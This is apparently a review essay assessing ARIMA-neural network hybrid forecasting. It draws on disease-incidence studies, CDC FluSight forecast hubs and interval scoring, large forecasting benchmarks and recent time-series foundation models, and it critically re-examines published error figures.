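Four studies of diseases that circulate every year paired SARIMA with a neural network, and all four had short records to work with. *Comparison of Two Hybrid Models for Forecasting the Incidence of Hemorrhagic Fever* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2015) covers a rodent-borne disease in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. *A hybrid seasonal prediction model for tuberculosis incidence in China* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2013) uses national data. *Application of a New Hybrid Model with Seasonal Auto-Regressive Integrated Moving Average* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2014) forecasts hand-foot-and-mouth disease in Shenzhen. *Seasonality and Trend Forecasting of Tuberculosis Prevalence Data in Eastern Cape* (Azeez, Obaromi and colleagues, 2016) covers a South African province.

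| Disease and place | Months of data | Months forecast or checked |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhagic fever, Jiangsu | 108 | 12 |
| Tuberculosis, China | 84 | 12 |
| Hand-foot-and-mouth disease, Shenzhen | 59 | 6 |
| Tuberculosis, Eastern Cape | 72 | 12 |

The networks were large for records of this length. Yu and colleagues' network had five lagged inputs and 15 hidden units, or 106 weights if every unit has a constant. A later study of childhood tuberculosis in Kenya, *Application of ARIMA, and hybrid ARIMA Models in predicting and forecasting tuberculosis*, reports that the Eastern Cape hybrid fitted better than SARIMA but notes that its designers checked it against only one year of data.

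Wu and colleagues write that earlier hybrids for schistosomiasis, hand-foot-and-mouth disease, dysentery and tuberculosis all forecast better than ARIMA alone. Their own results were more mixed. They fitted SARIMA to 96 months of data and forecast all of 2012 from a single origin. They compared two hybrids, with SARIMA as the only benchmark. The first hybrid used Zhang's residual design. The second gave SARIMA's forecast and the date to a generalized regression neural network (GRNN), which averages past outcomes that had similar inputs.

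| Model | MSE when fitted (× 10⁻⁴) | MSE in 2012 (× 10⁻⁴) | MAE in 2012 | MAPE in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 1.39 | 1.49 | 0.0090 | 48.6% |
| SARIMA with GRNN | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.0078 | 49.0% |
| SARIMA with residual network | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.0074 | 35.7% |

The GRNN hybrid had a higher percentage error than SARIMA, but this is weak evidence against the hybrid. About half of its total percentage error comes from August, when incidence was only 0.0025 and the hybrid forecast 0.0099.

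Its gain on the other two measures isn't evidence of a nonlinear pattern either. Wu and colleagues print all twelve forecasts, and the GRNN raised SARIMA's forecast by a similar amount every month, between 0.007 and 0.011. Adding a constant 0.0094 to each SARIMA forecast would have achieved over 90 per cent of the improvement in MSE, bringing it down to 1.01. SARIMA's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve months, and those for August and September were negative, which is impossible for incidence. Fitting SARIMA to the logarithm of incidence would have prevented negative forecasts and might also have removed some of the bias.

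The residual network had six lags and 35 hidden units, or 281 weights, and at most 77 training examples. Adding it to SARIMA cut the MSE by 80 per cent on the fitted data and by 37 per cent in 2012. All of the 2012 gain came from April and December, and over the other ten months the hybrid's MSE was 30 per cent higher than SARIMA's. A Diebold-Mariano statistic computed from the printed forecasts, without allowing for correlation, is about 1.1, which is well short of significance. The hybrid may well have been better than this SARIMA model, but one year of data is too little to establish that.

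### The Malaysian COVID-19 study

In *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, Mahmud et al. (2025) used an LSTM as the network in the residual design to forecast daily cases, recoveries and deaths in Malaysia from 4 January to 18 September 2021. They used the first 180 days for training, the next 39 for validation and the last 39 for testing. With 200 units and one input, such an LSTM has more than 160,000 weights.

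They compared the hybrid with ARIMA and an LSTM, but not with a naive forecast or the same day a week earlier.

| Series | Measure | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid | Hybrid against ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | RMSE | 1,602.8 | 1,831.0 | 1,581.6 | 1.3% lower |
| Cases | MAE | 1,325.9 | 1,545.0 | 1,297.8 | 2.1% lower |
| Recoveries | RMSE | 1,993.6 | 2,877.6 | 1,993.3 | 0.01% lower |
| Recoveries | MAE | 1,584.2 | 2,239.7 | 1,583.3 | 0.1% lower |
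| Deaths | RMSE | 60.05 | 155.91 | 59.37 | 1.1% lower |
| Deaths | MAE | 43.60 | 124.89 | 45.08 | 3.4% higher |

These differences are tiny, and on deaths, which model was better depends on the measure. Mahmud et al. nevertheless conclude that the hybrid consistently outperformed both single models, and recommend that health agencies consider using it. They also write in their discussion that the LSTM had much lower errors than ARIMA, but their tables show that it did worse on all three series, with an RMSE on deaths 2.6 times ARIMA's.

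Forecasters rarely need to difference data more than twice, so both ARIMA models are strange. The one for cases differences the data four times, which would multiply the variance of pure noise by 70. The one for deaths does so three times, but its moving-average coefficients, −1.997 and 1.000, almost exactly cancel two of those rounds, leaving a model close to a random walk.

The deaths model also failed its residual check badly. The Ljung-Box statistic of 48 implies a correlation of about 0.47, positive or negative, between neighbouring residuals. A one-coefficient linear correction could therefore have removed about a fifth of the residual variance in the fitted data. The LSTM lowered the test MSE by 2 per cent. Anything it learned from these residuals was probably part of a linear pattern that a better ARIMA model would have captured.

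Mahmud et al. ran Diebold-Mariano tests and found one significant gain over ARIMA, on deaths, with a statistic of 3.11 and a p-value of 0.021. These values are consistent with a test on seven forecasts, which could be those for the final week, 12 to 18 September, that they plot separately. ARIMA forecast about 225 deaths for each day of that week, but the actual count was 592 on one day and about 463 on another. These two errors alone would bring the MSE over the 39 test days to about 4,900, but the reported MSE is 3,606. The significant result therefore seems to come from different forecasts from those in the table, perhaps made from a much earlier origin. Mahmud et al. acknowledge that relying on a single split of the data limits their findings.

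### Forecasts submitted before the outcome

In a retrospective study, the researcher already knows how the epidemic went, uses corrected data and can try another network if the first one performs poorly. A forecast hub removes these advantages by having teams submit forecasts in a standard format every week, before the outcome is known. The hub stores the forecasts publicly and scores them afterward.

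The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run flu forecasting challenges, known as FluSight, since 2013–14, and supported a similar hub for COVID-19 from April 2020. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, each team that season forecast hospital admissions for the current week and up to three weeks ahead in every state, Puerto Rico and Washington DC. CDC ranked only models that submitted at least 75 per cent of the forecasts.

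Teams submit a whole distribution instead of one number. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, FluSight asked for 23 percentiles in 2024–25, which give a median and eleven ranges around it. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

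A lower interval score is better. Suppose one team gives a 95 per cent range of 80 to 120 admissions and another gives 60 to 140. If 100 patients arrive, each team's score is the width of its range, which is 40 for the first and 80 for the second. If 130 arrive, the first team's score rises by 40 points for each of the ten patients above its range, to 440, while the second team's stays at 80. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of all the ranges with the median's absolute error. A team can't improve its WIS for long by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

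Hubs then divide each model's WIS by the WIS of a baseline, whose median forecast is last week's figure. A model with a relative WIS below 1 beats the baseline.

### How the models ranked

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* covers 28 models over 79 weeks in 2020 and 2021. It reports that 18 of them beat the baseline and that the ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts, ranked first. The table lists this result alongside those from four flu seasons. The size of the gain for the last two flu seasons comes from *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026).

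| Forecast | Ensemble's WIS against the baseline | Models ahead of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 39% lower | none |
| Flu admissions, 2021–22 | 18% lower | CMU-TimeSeries |
| Flu admissions, 2022–23 | 23% lower | MOBS-GLEAM, CMU-TimeSeries, PSI-DICE, MIGHTE-Nsemble |
| Flu admissions, 2023–24 | 25% lower | UMass-flusion |
| Flu admissions, 2024–25 | 40% lower | at least PSI-PROF and CMU-TimeSeries |

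Mathis and colleagues report that a basic autoregression was among the models that beat the baseline in the first two flu seasons. CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model, ranked first in the first season and second in the next. MOBS-GLEAM and PSI-DICE are mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads. In 2021–22, only six of 23 models, counting the ensemble, beat the baseline, and one of the six was a random walk.

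Neural and other machine-learning models have had mixed results. On COVID-19 deaths, the deep-learning model GT-DeepCOVID had a relative WIS of 0.75, close to CMU-TimeSeries at 0.78. For flu in 2022–23, a pure machine-learning model scored 0.98, and Influpaint, a network that generates whole flu seasons as if they were images, scored 1.05. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that Influpaint improved substantially over three seasons but still did not outperform many existing methods. Its designers had only 20 real seasons of data, counting two surveillance systems separately, so they added 1,240 simulated seasons, a supply that a hospital fitting an LSTM to its own admissions does not have.

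COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of models were less accurate four weeks ahead than simply assuming that cases would stay the same. Their "hybrid" category had very high errors, but it contains mostly epidemiological models with added data, so this result isn't evidence about combining ARIMA with a neural network. In September 2021, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped including case forecasts beyond one week in its main ensemble because they were unreliable (*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

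In the 2024–25 season, the ensemble again forecast COVID-19 admissions best, with a mean WIS of 35.2 in the comparison Delphi cites, against 37.8 for the next best model. For flu, PSI-PROF scored 128.6, better than the ensemble's 140.8.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared model types over ten seasons up to 2024–25. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones when the target was the share of doctors' visits for flu-like illness. Since the target changed to hospital admissions, no type has consistently done best. CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year.

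CDC's flu ensemble uses the plain median of the submitted forecasts. Frutos and colleagues tested weights based on each model's recent accuracy. At least one weighted version beat the plain median each season, but it was a different version each time. For national admissions in 2022–23, a weighted mean trained on six weeks had a WIS 3.6 times that of the plain median. This is another example of the combination puzzle, with the added risk that a single extreme forecast can shift a mean substantially.

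None of the ranked models named here is described as an ARIMA model with a network correcting its residuals. Plain ARIMA has taken part, as NIH-Flu_ARIMA is among more than thirty models in a CDC (2026) chart of forecasts from February 2026. The hub is still running, and CDC was publishing forecasts for the new flu season in November 2026, so an ARIMA-LSTM team could enter the same test.

### Prediction intervals

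A hospital that expects 100 flu admissions next week and has 115 beds needs to know how likely it is to run out. If the 95 per cent range is 90 to 110, the hospital can probably carry on as usual, but a range of 60 to 150 may justify calling in extra staff. Knowing which range to believe is much more useful to the hospital than a slightly more accurate central forecast.

Most models give forecast ranges that are too narrow. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that the ranges from 16 of 22 models were not statistically accurate and attributed this to overconfidence. The ensembles do better, but their ranges can still fail when forecasts matter most. In the worst week of the 2022–23 flu season, the FluSight ensemble's 95 per cent ranges for four weeks ahead contained only 15 per cent of the outcomes.

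One hub result suggests that a hybrid can make 95 per cent forecast ranges more reliable. DeepGLEAM combines a neural network with GLEAM, a mechanistic model. For COVID-19 deaths, GLEAM's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome 71 per cent of the time, and DeepGLEAM's did so 91 per cent of the time. However, DeepGLEAM's 50 per cent ranges were too wide, containing 70 per cent of outcomes. Both models had a relative absolute error of 0.78, and DeepGLEAM's weighted interval score (WIS) was slightly worse, at 0.83 against 0.77. Adding the network therefore changed the stated uncertainty much more than the accuracy of the central forecast.

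ARIMA-network hybrids usually give less information about forecast uncertainty. ARIMA calculates a range for each forecast with a formula that assumes its errors have constant variance, but the network's correction is a single number. Shifting ARIMA's range by that number leaves its width unchanged, whether or not the correction made the forecast more reliable. Wu et al. and Mahmud et al. judged their hybrids only by the errors of single-number forecasts.

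The assumption of constant variance also fits epidemics poorly. Mahmud et al. report a test statistic for the deaths model that implies the residual variance was 68 times as large in the last third of the data as in the first, so typical errors grew about eightfold as deaths rose. A range based on the average error over the whole period would have been far too wide in January and too narrow in August.

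A forecaster can instead build the range from the hybrid's own errors on held-out data. If past and future errors behave alike, the next error falls outside the range of the last $n$ errors with probability $2/(n+1)$. A 95 per cent range therefore needs at least 39 held-out errors at each horizon. With twelve test months, the widest range covers only about 85 per cent of future errors. PARNN, which feeds ARIMA's errors to a network, avoids this limit by simulating many possible futures, but the accuracy of the simulated range depends on its assumptions about the errors.

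Forecast ranges should also widen the further ahead a model predicts. In *Forecasting Tuberculosis Incidence in Somalia*, a classical seasonal model called TBATS gives a 95 per cent range of 238 to 246 cases per 100,000 people for 2023 and 192 to 241 for 2030. A hybrid that forecasts tuberculosis several years ahead without a range leaves out this growing uncertainty, which planners need to know about.

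### What would justify public-health use

A hybrid would first have to achieve a better weighted interval score (WIS) than two simple alternatives: a forecast that repeats last week's value with a range around it, and an autoregression given the same data. Beating an ARIMA model like the one for Malaysian deaths would be only weak evidence that a hybrid improves forecasts.

The test should use the figures as they stood on each forecast date. Submitting forecasts live to a forecasting hub guarantees this. A team that can't wait can rerun past seasons from archived versions of the data, as long as it finalizes the model first. The results should report accuracy in the weeks around each peak separately, since a model can score well over a season by being accurate in the quiet months.

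Comparing forecasting models requires several seasons of data. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* ran 14 models on simulated epidemics, and each was the best at some point and the worst at another. Real seasons vary too. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

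An agency that already publishes an ensemble needs to know whether adding the hybrid lowers the ensemble's WIS or brings its ranges closer to their stated coverage. A middling hybrid could help if its errors differ from those of the other models, while a very accurate one might not if it duplicates CMU-TimeSeries. New entrants will probably also need time to improve, since Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately, significantly so in four seasons.

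## Whether hybrids beat strong benchmarks across many series

A hybrid may beat ARIMA on one series by luck, and researchers can choose which series to publish. Both problems shrink when a test covers hundreds or thousands of series. If the two methods were equally good, the hybrid would usually win on 47 to 53 per cent of 1,000 independent series, so a share of 60 per cent would be unlikely to be due to chance. Luck can have more influence in real collections because many of their series rise and fall together, but testing on a whole collection still makes failures much harder to leave out.

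### From M3 to M5

Before the large benchmarks of recent years, researchers often reused the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, which ended in 2000. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that eight statistical methods forecast 1,045 of the monthly series more accurately than popular machine-learning methods did, at every horizon and with far less computing. But a few years later, an overlapping team reran the comparison and found that ensembles of deep networks did better than most single statistical and machine-learning models, especially on monthly series and at long horizons.

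Nixtla, a forecasting software company, then compared those deep networks with an ensemble of four automatic statistical models, including ARIMA. The deep ensemble had a symmetric MAPE only about 0.4 percentage points lower and took about two weeks to run, while the statistical ensemble took minutes. None of these reruns included a residual hybrid.

The M5 competition of 2020 used daily Walmart sales, with 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores. Contestants forecast 28 days ahead and could use prices and calendar events. The winner averaged several sets of decision trees, each trained on many series at once, and its error was more than 20 per cent lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. The result favoured global models that use outside information, whereas a residual hybrid normally learns from one series and its own past errors.

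### Models that arrive already trained

Time-series foundation models take the global approach much further. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), Google's latest model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic data points. It cuts a series into patches of 32 values, passes them through a transformer and fills in the whole forecast period at once. For each future step, it gives nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

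The shop from the earlier examples would give the model its past sales and get a forecast. This is called zero-shot forecasting because the model forecasts a new series without changing its weights. It avoids the estimation error that a residual network adds when it trains on one shop's data, but its forecast may include patterns that this shop's sales don't have.

### How far ahead the foundation models are

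Two public benchmarks dominate this research. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks in seven fields, and Red Hat Research Quarterly calls it the field's de facto leaderboard. Amazon researchers Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) introduced the other, *fev-bench*, which has 100 tasks, 46 of them with outside information such as promotions or weather.

Shchur and colleagues score each model by its error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, averaged geometrically over the $R$ tasks:

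$$\text{relative error} = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/R}$$

Halving the error on one task therefore cancels out doubling it on another. The table shows their published MASE scores converted to this form. The statistical ensemble takes the median forecast of four simple models, including ARIMA, and placed sixth in the M4 competition.

| Model | Type | Relative error | Against the statistical ensemble | Seconds per 100 series |
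|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | foundation model | 0.645 | 23% lower | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | foundation model | 0.698 | 17% lower | 1.9 |
| TiRex | foundation model | 0.700 | 16% lower | 0.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | foundation model | 0.735 | 12% lower | 0.3 |
| CatBoost | decision trees trained on each task | 0.763 | 9% lower | 29.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | network trained on each task | 0.795 | 5% lower | 828.8 |
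| Statistical ensemble | classical models | 0.836 | – | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 1.000 | 20% higher | 0.5 |

The ensemble failed on four tasks, so Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score on those. If it had done as well there as elsewhere, its relative error would have been about 0.83, which hardly changes the comparison. Chronos-2 also used outside information that the ensemble did not. On the 42 tasks where such information changes over time, using it lowered Chronos-2's error by about 10 per cent on a measure that scores whole distributions. But TiRex doesn't use outside information either, and it was still 16 per cent better than the ensemble.

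None of the 21 models in the paper is an ARIMA-network hybrid, and neither is any of the leading entries described here from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark created by Salesforce. In Salesforce's first GIFT-Eval results, the top model was PatchTST, a transformer trained separately on each data set. By July 2025, automatic exponential smoothing ranked 35th, according to the benchmark's update notes.

The top-ranked model has changed several times since. IBM Research counts earlier versions of its own small models among the top performers of 2024 and 2025. In July 2026, Racine.ai claimed first place for *RacineCast-1*, a fixed weighted average of foundation models. In August, Jain and Sen reported that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on the GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME benchmarks. Red Hat points out that new models often change the training data, training method and architecture together,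 so it's hard to tell which change helped. Papers on hybrids often have the same problem.

Foundation models also did well on other collections. On the *BOOM leaderboard*, which uses data from monitoring computer systems, Datadog's Toto had a MASE 25 per cent lower than that of automatic ARIMA, though ARIMA had a better average rank than three of the ten pretrained models. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas found that six foundation models forecast energy, traffic and financial data better than statistical models and a network trained for the task, but they warned of a trade-off between accuracy and well-calibrated forecast ranges.

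### When the model may have seen the answers

ARIMA learns only from the past of the series it forecasts. A foundation model may have trained on the test values or on closely related series, which is a form of data leakage. A 2025 study cited by Rob Hyndman, a leading forecasting researcher, found that of 401 data sets used to test 22 foundation models, only 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) adds that leakage can also be indirect. For example, training on one country's sales during the pandemic gives a model information about sales elsewhere in the same months.

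GIFT-Eval lets users limit its ranking to models whose developers report no leakage. Shchur and colleagues also rely on developers' reports, but they replace a model's result on any leaked task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model. This stops models from benefiting from memorised test data. But 28 per cent of the results credited to the model Moirai-2.0 are therefore Chronos-Bolt's, and reporting a leak would improve the results of a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt. When Shchur and colleagues instead excluded Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks with reported leakage for any other model, the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same.

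Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist is a stronger safeguard, as disease-forecasting hubs have shown. TS-Arena does this for foundation models and statistical baselines. However, developers may have to wait months for results.

Weak statistical benchmarks can also exaggerate the foundation models' lead. Hyndman says papers routinely compare foundation models with poorly tuned classical models, or leave out the combinations that did well in competitions. The choice of software can also matter. In one simulated test with 96 months of data, exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41 in a popular Python package and 1.04 in R, because the Python version estimated the seasonal coefficient poorly.

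### An old hybrid against new models

That simulated test comes from Ebrahim and El-Kotory's *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which also has the closest thing to a direct comparison between a hybrid and current foundation models. They ran recent models on the official test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series and compared the results with the forecasts contestants submitted in 2018. They scored the forecasts with M4's overall weighted average (OWA), which is the mean of symmetric MAPE and MASE after each is divided by Naïve 2's score.

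| Method | Type | OWA | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | learned average of nine methods | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| Smyl's entry | jointly trained hybrid | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| TiRex | foundation model | 0.855 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | foundation model | 0.860 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | foundation model | 0.862 | 0.929 |
| Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | simple average | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | single model | 0.891 | 0.939 |
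| Naïve 2 | benchmark | 1.000 | 1.092 |

Smyl's hybrid, by then eight years old, still had a slightly lower error than the foundation models. This is the best result for any hybrid in a broad comparison with current models, but the margin over TimesFM-3 is under 2 per cent, and a rank-based test found no significant difference between them. Smyl's model had also trained on the M4 series, while TimesFM-3 forecast them without training on the task. Like the hybrid's original win, this result provides little evidence about whether correcting ARIMA improves forecasts of a single series.

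The foundation models' lead over classical methods is also far smaller here than on fev-bench. TimesFM-3's OWA was only 0.7 per cent lower than the simple average's and 3 per cent lower than ARIMA's. One likely reason is that the M4 sample consists of monthly series with a median of 281 past values, which suit classical models well. Most fev-bench tasks use weekly, daily or more frequent values, often with several overlapping cycles.

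Ebrahim and El-Kotory also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented training data of TimesFM-3 ended. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.540. TiRex and the simple average both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The differences between these methods were not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 did worse on a few series where it extended recent movements too far, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024. Regardless of leaderboard rankings, a hybrid for monthly economic data therefore still has to beat a well-fitted ARIMA model.

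### Two broad tests of ARIMA hybrids

Liu and colleagues, whose traffic results appear in an earlier section, tested the same residual hybrid on nine data sets covering electricity, exchange rates, weather, traffic, illness and power transformers. The hybrid's MSE was 31 to 62 per cent lower than ARIMA's, but only 1.8 to 3.1 per cent lower than that of TimesNet, the best single network in the comparison.

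Even a small gain on all nine data sets would be useful. But Liu and colleagues report only one horizon for each in their main comparison, although they describe testing four on most of them, and they included neither a naive forecast nor a foundation model. Removing ARIMA from the hybrid raised its MSE by 13 to 32 per cent, but the remaining network was worse than TimesNet on every data set, so ARIMA may have been making up for a fairly weak network. Training TimesNet on ARIMA's residuals would have shown whether ARIMA also helps a strong network.

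Some of the figures also conflict. The version without a network should be plain ARIMA, yet its MSE is 8 to 29 per cent lower than the one they report for ARIMA elsewhere. The weights are harder still to explain. In one version of the design, the hybrid takes a weighted average of ARIMA's forecast $\hat{L}$ and the corrected forecast $\hat{L} + \hat{e}$, which simplifies to

$$\alpha\hat{L} + (1-\alpha)(\hat{L}+\hat{e}) = \hat{L} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{e}$$

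For electricity up to 96 hours ahead, the reported $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the hybrid applies only a fifth of the correction. Even if the network predicted every residual perfectly, four-fifths of each ARIMA error would remain, and the MSE would be 0.64 times ARIMA's 0.2287, or 0.146. The reported MSE is 0.0861, which the hybrid could reach only if the network predicted residuals about twice their real size. The weights and the errors more likely come from different versions of the model, so it's hard to know which design the results support.

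The second test used many more series but no neural network. In *A Robust Hybrid Forecasting Framework for the M3 and M4 Competitions*, Ekiz Yılmaz and Yapar (2025) combined ARIMA with Ata, a relative of exponential smoothing whose smoothing weights shrink as the series gets longer. For each series, they generated seven versions of Ata and kept both the one that fitted past data best and the median performer, to guard against overfitting. They used a grid search to choose how to combine these with ARIMA for yearly, quarterly, monthly and other data.

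They report that this combination would have come first in M3 and second in M4. Both competitions' test values had been public for years, so the ranks aren't directly comparable with those of contestants, who forecast without seeing them. The result is still a useful control, because if combining two statistical models can improve on ARIMA across thousands of series, a similar gain from an ARIMA-network hybrid doesn't show that the network captured a nonlinear pattern.

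### Adding statistics to a foundation model

In 2026, a forecaster can combine the two traditions by starting from a foundation model instead of an untrained network. The simplest way is to average its forecasts with a statistical model's. On the M4 sample, TimesFM-3 and the simple average of classical models had the same MASE, 0.929. As with RMSE, the MASE of an average of two forecasts can't exceed the average of their MASEs, so an equal-weight average of these two would have scored 0.929 at worst. On the US economic series, an equal-weight average of ARIMA and TimesFM-3 would have scored at most 0.574, better than TimesFM-3 alone but perhaps worse than ARIMA.

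RacineCast-1 shows that averaging forecasts can improve leaderboard scores, although all the named models in its blend are foundation models. Racine.ai set the weights before testing but chose the published blend from 28 candidates, so part of its narrow lead may be luck.

MORA, the mostly linear correction method described earlier, also lowered the errors of three foundation models by an average of 7 to 24 per cent, depending on how much history the models received. This reverses Zhang's order, since the large network forecasts first and a simple statistical model then corrects its errors.

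Extra inputs improve forecasts less reliably. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 on simulated seasonal data and gave it the month of the year, encoded as a sine and a cosine. Its error rose in seven of eight settings, so the model evidently made poor use of information that SARIMA relies on.

### Where a local hybrid might still compete

Recent evidence suggests that small local models are not especially well suited to single short series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeated the M4 test with only the last two or four years of each series. The table gives the MASE.

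| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3's error was 11 per cent lower than ARIMA's with two years of data and only 1 per cent lower with the full history. Two years contain just two seasonal cycles, and in the simulations automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model from so little data. The shortage of data would limit a residual network even more, because with twelve lags it would have at most twelve training examples.

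Longer series with a slowly changing seasonal pattern suit ARIMA better. On simulated series of this kind with at least four years of monthly data, its error was 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's. A residual hybrid could also beat TimesFM-3 on these series, but only because it contains ARIMA. The simulated series followed a seasonal ARIMA process, so a correctly fitted ARIMA model would leave only noise for the network to learn.

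Foundation models are also weak at long horizons. When a simulated series had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Its MASE was 8.4, compared with 2.5 for ARIMA and 1.1 for the seasonal naive forecast. A residual hybrid could avoid that mistake by staying close to ARIMA, but ARIMA alone would avoid it too, and the seasonal naive forecast was more accurate than ARIMA.

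Limited computing power is no longer much of a reason to choose a hybrid. Automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, mostly because it tries many models. TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on twelve threads, or about 0.6 seconds of processor time, and needed no graphics card. It uses about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, too much for many small devices, but FlowState, an IBM foundation model, has only about 2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues used about 500 hours of graphics-card time to tune and train their hybrids. A small residual network would need far less computing time, but it would still have to run in addition to ARIMA.

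A model's licence can matter more than its speed. Google released TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only, so a shop would need a separate agreement to plan its orders with them. But Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 have permissive licences, so a local hybrid is rarely a business's only option.

A bank or a hospital may have to explain its forecasts to a regulator. Hyndman describes well-built statistical models as transparent and easy to explain, and a residual hybrid keeps some of that advantage. The shop can say that ARIMA forecast 106.4 units and that the network lowered this to 105.5, but it can't easily say why the network did so. Plain ARIMA is safer if every part of the forecast needs a reason, though a hybrid with a cap on its correction might be acceptable if only large adjustments need one.

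A local model probably has its best chance when outside drivers are known in advance. A fuel distributor knows next month's flight schedule, and a shop knows when its promotions will run. SARIMAX can estimate the effects of these drivers with a few coefficients, and a network might then learn how they interact, for instance that a promotion sells more ice cream on hot days. But the foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 now accept the same information without training, so a local hybrid has to beat them with identical inputs. Hyndman advises organisations to run rolling-origin tests on their own data instead of trusting a leaderboard. The shop would forecast several past promotions with the hybrid, SARIMAX alone and a foundation model, using only what it knew before each promotion began.
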